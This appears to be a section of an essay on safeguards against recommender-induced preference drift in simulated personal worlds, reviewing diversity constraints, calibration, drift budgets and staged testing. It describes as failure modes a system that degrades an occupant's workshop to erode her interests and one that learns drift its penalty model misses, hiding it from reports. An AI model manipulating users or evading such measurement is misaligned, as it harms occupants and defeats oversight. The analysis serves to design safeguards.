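The entropy floor sets a minimum for how evenly a person's choices are spread. With three activities, the maximum entropy is 1.10. When Ruth entered her world, she spent four hours a day on craft, three on company and three on entertainment, which gives an entropy of 1.09. She now spends two, two and six, which gives 0.95. A floor of 1.0 would rule out her present day, while 0.9 would allow it. But six hours of cabinetmaking and two each of company and entertainment would also score 0.95, because entropy doesn't depend on which activity dominates.

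*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) applies the floor to what people choose over time. It argues that the floor can also help the recommender, because someone who has gone far into one kind of content may be hard to draw back when that content stops performing well. The paper proves that a recommender can learn a person's changing preferences and still perform almost as well as the best varied plan of a certain kind. The recommender's average shortfall against that plan roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. The proof assumes that the person always has some chance of choosing anything on the menu, an assumption that would fail for someone who had completely lost interest in something.

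Some systems reward variety without requiring a minimum level of it. *Multimodal Decoupling for Diversified Recommendation through Semantic and Structural Shaping* (2026) describes a recommender whose training includes a weighted bonus for spreading recommendations across categories. Training can reduce variety whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost bonus, so a bonus protects people less reliably than a required minimum.

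Re-ranking for dissimilarity works on one list at a time, so a service could vary each list and still offer the same jazz and folk every day. Suppose it has just picked a jazz track and gives relevance and dissimilarity equal weight (λ = 0.5). Another jazz track with relevance 0.9 and similarity 0.95 scores −0.025, while a folk song with relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.1 scores 0.25, so the folk song comes next. The measure of similarity also matters. *Performative Recommendation* (2023) found in experiments that training a system to increase one measure of diversity also improved another, but by less than training on that other measure directly.

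Random exploration recommends each kind of item in proportion to its share of the catalogue. If 10 per cent of recommendations are random (ε = 0.1) and folk songs make up 1 per cent of the catalogue, random picks will produce about one folk song in every 1,000 recommendations. Choosing a category at random first, and then an item within it, would give small categories a better chance.

### Why matching past interests can preserve drift

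Calibration is the constraint most tailored to the individual user. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, give the example of a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and should therefore get about 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action. An ordinary recommender might give her almost only romances, since each one is slightly more likely to please her. Calibration stops the larger interest from crowding out the smaller one, an advantage that *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) also emphasizes.

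The system usually makes a long list of candidates first and then re-ranks it to maximize

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

The sum is zero when the recommendations exactly match what the viewer watched in the past. If she got 90 per cent romance and 10 per cent action, the sum would be about 0.15.

The weakness of this method is that Ruth's past may already reflect the system's influence. If the system matches her last month, it will plan six hours of entertainment a day, and the formula will give that plan a perfect score of zero. Measured against her first month, the same plan scores 0.19. Averaging over her whole history doesn't solve the problem. If her entertainment rose steadily from three hours to six over two years, the average would be 4.5 hours, and it would keep rising as new months were added.

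Researchers have tried to make calibration track people's preferences more closely, for example by giving recent choices more weight. *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) proposes measuring calibration against a person's changing preferences instead of a fixed profile. This helps someone whose interests have changed on their own, but it also makes the system adapt to induced drift sooner. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach add that calibration can reduce variety for anyone whose history covers only one theme.

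Ruth could choose the target mix herself instead of having it inferred from her recent behaviour. She would write it down before she enters and revise it at the renewals described earlier. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), which concerns home pages that mix music, podcasts and audiobooks, notes that earlier systems took the target either from users' histories or from the company's goals.

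There is little evidence about how calibration affects people. Of the 53 papers in Corrêa da Silva and Jannach's survey, 88 per cent tested it only on existing data. Just one reported a live experiment, which calibrated recommendations to users' habits regarding item popularity rather than to their interests. It promoted less popular items without lowering click rates, but Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that such tests are usually too short to predict long-term effects.

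### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

The academics who tested chronological feeds with Meta during the 2020 US election also tried to widen people's political exposure by demoting posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. This had no effect on polarization (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*).

Stray and colleagues then ran a larger set of tests, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned each person to one of five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings. The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

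| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
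| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five algorithms, polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. This decrease is about as large as the average increase in the United States over two and a half years.

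The results give only weak support to variety in itself. One of the three algorithms that brought in new material had a significant effect, and so did one of the two that only reordered existing posts. The experiment was too small to show whether the algorithms differed in their effects. Diverse Approval may even have narrowed some feeds, since it removed political posts that appealed to only one side. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge organizers' summary for general readers, suggests that the Meta experiment failed because it showed people more content from the other side without selecting content that bridges the divide.

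The changes did not consistently reduce engagement. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. However, people reported slightly worse experiences overall (by 0.038 standard deviations), with larger drops for Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), which both introduced unfamiliar posts. The changes had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between groups or support for political violence, though general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

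The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. The organizers expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted these algorithms for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to them. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

An experiment on YouTube shows more directly how recommendations change what people watch. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For two weeks, a browser extension played balanced news videos in the background of one group's browsers every ten minutes, so that YouTube would recommend more news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section.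 A control group saw no change.

| Group with background news | Before | During the two weeks | The week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

The banner had no detectable effect. People with the changed recommendations also saw a more politically mixed selection of news and used YouTube no less than before, but their political participation, beliefs, polarization and support for democratic norms did not detectably change. News viewing fell by more than half once the background videos stopped, even though YouTube kept recommending news, so only part of the new habit lasted a week.

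Yu and colleagues also found that a 1 per cent increase in the proportion of news recommended led to a 0.16 per cent increase in the proportion watched the next day. The same increase in watching raised recommendations by only 0.02 per cent. This suggests that keeping a usable workshop as part of Ruth's day would help her more than a message reminding her that she once liked it.

### The missing measurement

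The experiments on social media and YouTube measured what people saw, what they watched and how they felt about politics, but not whether they kept a wide range of interests. A safeguard against preference drift needs to protect that range. Someone can watch more news for a month while losing interest in music, gardening and friends.

In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) studied 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little about electronic music. Participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group's mixes covered a wide range of electronic music, and the other group's covered a narrow range. Participants answered questions about their openness to the genre before, during and four weeks after this period.

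The share of people who were fairly open to electronic music rose from 73 to 86 per cent with varied mixes and from 76 to 82 per cent with narrow ones. The difference between these increases is about three people, too few to attribute the larger increase to variety. Every group received mixes, so the study can't show how much openness would have risen without them.

Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group opened a playlist to explore further, compared with 9 in the narrow group. Some did so even after sessions that most of the group disliked. A system that judged variety by immediate ratings could therefore drop sessions that led people to explore. But the study measured interest in only one unfamiliar genre, and nobody appears to have tested whether a diversity constraint helps people keep their existing interests over several years.

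### When variety is itself an influence

One objection is that a designer who adds history programmes to someone's evening is trying to affect what she watches, and may affect what she comes to like. Yu and colleagues reply by analogy that if people want ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner, a platform that serves only those is acting less responsibly than one that also offers oatmeal and soup. They acknowledge that their premise, that citizens should follow verified news, is open to criticism.

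Comparing a feed to a diet works best where people broadly agree about what is good for them. Nutritionists can explain why soup is healthier than cake, but no comparable authority can say that someone should prefer cabinetmaking to television. A better argument for variety in a feed is that it keeps options open. Every feed already favours some things over others, and people can ignore items added for variety but can't choose something they never see. The designer doesn't need to know which option is best for this argument to hold.

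Keeping a wide range of experience available has limits. Unwanted options take up people's time, and in Jiang and colleagues' model, repeatedly offering someone things she ignores makes her like them less. Designers can't offer everything, so they still have to decide which options to keep open. Participants also had worse experiences with added news and surprising political posts, which is a real drawback even if some people would accept it on reflection.

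The defence also supports requirements on what the system offers much better than requirements on what the occupant chooses. Suppose a violinist happily practises for nine hours a day. If the system must offer a minimum share of other activities, she remains free to turn them down. An entropy floor on her choices would make her devotion count as a fault and give the system an incentive to influence her to practise less. Such a floor may suit a platform that wants varied consumption for its own purposes, but in a safeguard against induced drift it would create the incentive that other safeguards try to remove. For a personal world, a designer should therefore constrain what the system makes available and leave the occupant to choose.

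### Variety inside a personal world

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a category. If "craft" includes watching a programme about cabinetmakers, the system can meet a minimum share of craft without offering any time in a workshop. Broad labels can also miss important differences within a category. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, point out that labels such as genre don't capture how a political video frames its subject.

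Ghasemian and colleagues gave three language models written instructions for reordering real YouTube recommendations. When told only to suit the viewer, the models narrowed the range of political views. When the instruction also called for broader views and less conspiratorial or extreme content, all three models substantially reduced the conspiratorial and extreme content. But people have to decide what the instruction means. When two research assistants judged whether 300 videos were conspiratorial or extreme, their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ghasemian and colleagues conclude that the wording of such an instruction is a choice about values.

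The person using the system can make some of these choices. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) describes a prototype that lets readers set their own limits on each type of content. Ruth could likewise define her categories before she enters, with help from the independent assessor. She should describe activities by what they involve, such as making a physical object that can fail or talking with someone who may disagree. The system should not be able to reclassify anything.

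Even when a category of experience is well defined, the system can offer it in a way that puts the person off. If the rules require it to offer two hours in the workshop each day, it could schedule them late at night and make one joint in five split. Ruth would turn them down, and if her interest followed Jiang and colleagues' rule, each refusal would make her like the craft a little less. The rules therefore need to fix the conditions as well as the amount, for example by requiring the hours to be at a time she used to choose, with one joint in twenty splitting.

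Whether simulated experiences count as variety depends on what the variety is meant to preserve. If a simulated workshop behaves realistically, the skill and patience Ruth practises there are real. A simulated forest may help her keep enjoying walks. Simulation is less reliable for exposing her to opposing views, because a simulated friend may disagree with her only as far as the system's objective allows. Ten simulated friends with different personalities could all have this same limit.

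*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated online shopping with recommenders that represent each product as a sequence of codes and generate the codes for the next suggestion. Language models acted as shoppers through 15 rounds of recommendation, choice and retraining. The shoppers generally saw a wider range of products than they did with conventional recommenders, but the codes that the systems generated could still become more concentrated. This is indirect evidence that counting the different items a person sees can miss a loss of variety in what the system generates. A count of different programmes or characters would be an even weaker measure of how much Ruth's world varies, because her system would create nearly everything she encounters instead of choosing among existing products.

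The growing catalogue that Jiang and colleagues propose as a remedy has the same problem. A personal world could produce a new quiz show every evening, and Ruth's interests could still narrow to quiz shows. New items help her only if some are kinds of experience she hasn't already had many times.

For these reasons, a personal world probably needs regular contact with people outside it, though no experiment has tested this. Outsiders can bring in things the system did not select, such as a bad joke, a request for help or an invitation. The system should not choose these people, edit what they say or decide when they call. Some of them should also live outside personal worlds, for the same reason her trustees should.

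The contact should be an offer, like the workshop hours, because Ruth may prefer a quiet life, as many people do. But if she refuses every visit for a year, the assessor should ask her why in person and check whether the system gave her something unusually enjoyable to do each time a visitor was due.

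## Combining the safeguards and testing the result

A visitor from outside may give Ruth a new interest. The diversity rules are partly meant to make this possible, but a penalty on predicted drift would count it against the system. Designers who combine safeguards will meet several such conflicts. They should decide beforehand which rule takes priority, because a system that can trade the rules off will do so in whatever way raises its reward.

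### Conflicts between safeguards

Tools that widen people's tastes can also change them. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), participants picked a music genre, often one far from their usual tastes, and explored it in four sessions over six weeks. By the end, their most-played Spotify tracks had moved slightly closer to that genre. Everyone used the tool, so this shift might have other causes. But participants were randomly given a first playlist that was either typical of the genre or close to their existing tastes, and those who started with the typical playlist moved further. The starting playlist therefore affected how far their listening moved, even though they had picked the genre themselves.

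A drift penalty would discourage a system from offering such a tool. Suppose introducing Ruth to a boatbuilder would raise her evening reports by 0.4 points and shift 0.2 hours of her preferred day, and the penalty is 5 points per hour. The introduction scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the system would avoid it or make the meeting dull. The variety requirement should take precedence here, and the designer can arrange this by building the same requirement into the baseline. If Ruth would also have met the boatbuilder under the baseline, the interest that follows incurs no penalty. However, this creates a loophole. A system that chooses which activities satisfy the requirement could pick the ones that push her toward the preferences from which it gains most, so someone else has to choose them.

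A veto set by a person's earlier self can block a change the person now endorses, as when Alice orders the fast food she once told her assistant to refuse. Under the terms already set for Ruth's world, her early limits on the system's methods hold, while her present view of how to spend her day prevails after the waiting period. But the system may have produced the wish it now has to follow. Carroll and colleagues (2024) suspect that no definitive account of optimal behaviour exists once preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one.

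A penalty can also hide the drift that a report should disclose, because the system may learn to favour preference changes that the prediction misses. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the learned user model's scores differed from the true ones, which hints at this problem.

| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True users | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
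| No penalty | Users simulated by the model | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Penalty | True users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalty | Users simulated by the model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

In both pairs, the estimate became more favourable relative to the truth when the recommender had trained on the model that scored it. Two pairs from one simulation are weak evidence, but they support keeping the measures separate. The drift report should rely on the assessor's questions, which the system never trains on, and should stand when it disagrees with the penalty's estimate. Using Ruth's answers to correct the penalty, as engineers will want to do, would make the system start training against those answers too. As a compromise, the assessor could tell the engineers how large the error is without giving them the questions.

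### A budget for drift

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose regulating how a person's preferences change over time. Under their proposal, a system should pursue her well-being only within limits on how it changes her.

They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ruth may want to watch another episode tonight, plan to finish a cabinet by Friday, think of herself as a maker, and value patience. The layers can conflict, and a system that learns only from her evenings will mostly learn about the first. Kanwal and Tran set five conditions on acceptable change:

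- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a set level.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back with the preferences she has at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: the system may move her preferences only so far from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs that her preferences depend on must not become less accurate on average.
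- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open.

Complete drift can satisfy the first two conditions. Once Ruth no longer thinks of herself as a maker, watching television all day causes her no inner conflict and no regret. Bounded influence is the condition most likely to catch this, because it compares her with a course her preferences could have taken under a different policy:

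Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step t

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy and θₜ is the person's preferences at step t. E is the average over possible outcomes, and d measures the distance between the two averages. B is the budget for the whole period.

Because the budget covers a sum, a lasting change uses some of it at every step. A shift of 0.5 exhausts a budget of 3 in six steps, even if nothing else changes. This helps catch slow drift, but any permanent change eventually exceeds the budget, so somebody has to decide when the count may restart.

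Two details need attention before anyone builds this. Kanwal and Tran describe δₘₐₓ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline at any moment. With δₘₐₓ = 1, a sudden jump of 0.9 from the baseline would pass. A real speed limit would compare Δ(t) with Δ(t − 1). Averaging preferences across possible futures can also hide influence. If a policy had an equal chance of making Ruth obsessed with her craft or indifferent to it, her average preference might match the baseline. Measuring the distance in each possible future, then averaging those distances, would avoid this.

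*Constructive Alignment* is a framework and includes no experiment. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline. They warn that staying near a baseline of no intervention can be wrong when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would put personal worlds under the strictest requirements.

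### Ruth's year

The figures in this case are illustrative. Ruth changes faster than in the earlier examples. Over one year, her craft time falls from four hours a day to one, while her evening reports rise.

Every three months the assessor meets her outside her world and asks her to divide up an imagined ten-hour day in which one joint in twenty splits. Her answers match the days she actually lives. The baseline is the average answer of a comparison group in worlds with fixed settings. The distance is the number of hours that would have to move between activities to turn her answer into the group's. Her designer allows a total distance of 3 hours over the year, with no single distance above 2.

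| Month | Craft hours Ruth chooses | Craft hours the group chooses | Gap | Total, without a restart | Evening report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 8.1 |

At month six, the assessor tells Ruth that just over half the budget is gone, and the system continues. At month nine, the total passes 3, although the gap is still below 2. Her evening reports rise throughout, so they give no warning.

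The system stops adapting that day, and the workshop returns to the settings it had when Ruth entered. The assessor speaks to her first and then to her trustees. Ruth learns that the craft time she wants has fallen by 2.2 hours, compared with 0.3 in the comparison group, and that her satisfaction has risen. She also hears what the independent log shows about her workshop and programmes. She listens to the recording she made on entry about why she loved the work, but nobody can order her to return to it.

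If the log shows joints splitting more and more often from the second month, before Ruth's interest fell, the system has used a forbidden method, and her approval doesn't excuse that. She may still spend her days as she likes, but the system stays frozen until engineers have found and removed the cause. The company also has to check its other occupants.

Suppose instead that the workshop never changed and the programmes got better. Ruth has a month to think, and spends two weeks of it outside her world with a real workshop nearby. If she still wants less craft, the plan follows her wishes, and by month twelve she is down to one hour of craft.

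The system gets no reward for her endorsement, but the endorsement restarts the count from her new answers. Otherwise, her gap of 2.6 would exceed the limit of 2 at every later interview. Her drift reports still show the comparison with her entry, and after a second breach within two years, the count can restart only if her trustees agree. As with renewals of her early wishes, a series of approved changes could still add up to a very large change in her preferences.

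If Ruth does not endorse the change, the system goes back to planning four hours of craft under the agreed conditions, and she decides each day whether to turn up. If she can't decide whether to endorse the change, the settings stay fixed until the next interview.

### When the same alarm is false

Now suppose Ruth has always been shy, and the system suggests a choir outside her usual life, which she loves. By month nine she would choose 3.7 hours of craft, 4.9 of company and 1.4 of entertainment, while the comparison group would choose 3.7, 3 and 3.3. The gap is again 1.9. If it grew at the same pace as before, the total is again 3.5 and the alarm goes off on the same day.

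Most people would be glad for her. But freezing the system could stop her rehearsal reminders, and an official inquiry into her new friendships might embarrass her into dropping them. Carroll and colleagues accepted this kind of drawback in their 2022 paper. No list of safe changes is likely to be complete, so a method that penalizes everything not on it will penalize some harmless policies.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when harmful drift is rare. Suppose the budget catches 80 per cent of harmful drift and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If 100 of 1,000 occupants are drifting harmfully, there will be 80 real alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 are, there will be 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones. A larger budget would produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful drift.

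Ruth could reduce the problem by listing some changes she hopes for before she enters and giving those a larger budget. If she lists more company, that budget should cover only people outside, or the system could use it for simulated friends. But she can't list interests she hasn't imagined. Kanwal and Tran suggest fitting the baseline to the context, for example by comparing a teaching system with a human tutor. Ruth's new sociability may differ little from the change an encouraging friend might have brought about. The designer would have to choose that comparison before the alarm, since almost any change looks normal against a baseline chosen afterwards.

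The first response can also be milder. If the log shows no forbidden method, the assessor could freeze only the settings most closely linked to the change, and talk to Ruth before freezing any others.

### Four stages of testing

Engineers can begin with simulated occupants, whose true preferences they can look up. Turning each of the five safeguards on or off gives 32 combinations, which are practical to test in simulation but hardly with people. Some simulated occupants should have a weakness, such as losing interest in a craft after repeated failures, so that engineers can see whether the system exploits it. Engineers can recognize a failure when an occupant's true preferences drift past the cap while the system's estimate stays below it.

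Passing this stage proves little about real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people across 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. AI agents also succeeded more often with the simulated users. A simulated Ruth might tolerate splitting joints that would make the real Ruth leave her workshop.

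The next stage is a small trial in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to adaptive worlds with all the safeguards or to worlds with fixed settings. It should begin with a few people for a few days and grow only if nothing goes wrong. Kirk and colleagues took similar care with their relationship-seeking chatbots. They tested the versions on 297 people before the four-week trial and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Their results suggest that one sign of failure would be more people in the adaptive group than in the fixed-settings group coming to want the experience more while liking it less.

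Early groups will be too small to detect a modest increase in that pattern. Results from 20 volunteers can justify stopping a disastrous system, but they can't show that a system is free of subtle harm. Detecting the one extra case per 23 users in that trial, a difference of about 4 percentage points, takes roughly 1,450 people per group. When people also discussed personal matters with those chatbots, there was one extra case per 11 users, which would take about 330 people per group to detect.

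As the trial grows, an outside assessor should question both groups on dates fixed in advance and unknown to the system. A gap between the groups that keeps growing without slowing down is the sign of failure at this stage. By contrast, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that when the quality of Google's search ads changed, users' willingness to click on them also changed but gradually settled at a new level. Ruth's gap grew by 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, without settling. However, the Google results describe groups, and an individual's answers will be much noisier.

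Google's researchers also found a way to track such changes during an experiment. Each day they gave the new version to a fresh random sample of users who normally had the old one, and compared them with users who had been on the new version all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so any difference between them came from what they had seen before. Researchers could adapt this method by having occupants of both kinds of world spend an afternoon in the same standard workshop.

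The last stage is a period away from the system. After an experiment ended, Hohnhold and colleagues gave both groups the same version and attributed any remaining difference to a change in the users. Occupants from both groups could spend a month in similar ordinary surroundings and then answer the fixed questions again. The safeguards fail the test if the preferences of those from adaptive worlds still differ from the other group's in a direction they had not asked for on entry. They also fail if those from adaptive worlds are more desperate to return than the others without having enjoyed their worlds more.

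Some changes may fade quickly. In the music study by Porcaro and colleagues, listeners were more open to electronic music right after four weeks of daily mixes, but the increase was no longer statistically significant a month later. The researchers concluded that the influence fades quickly once exposure stops. However, the estimated effects at the two times were close, so the study is weak evidence of a rapid decline.

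A strong wish to return is also hard to interpret. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with people who had romantic relationships with AI companions. One participant could not stay away for more than a few days and compared leaving to taking drugs. Another returned after about a year because of loneliness and thought a more active social life would have reduced the need. The month away should give both groups work to do and people to see, or it will mostly measure how lonely they are while away.
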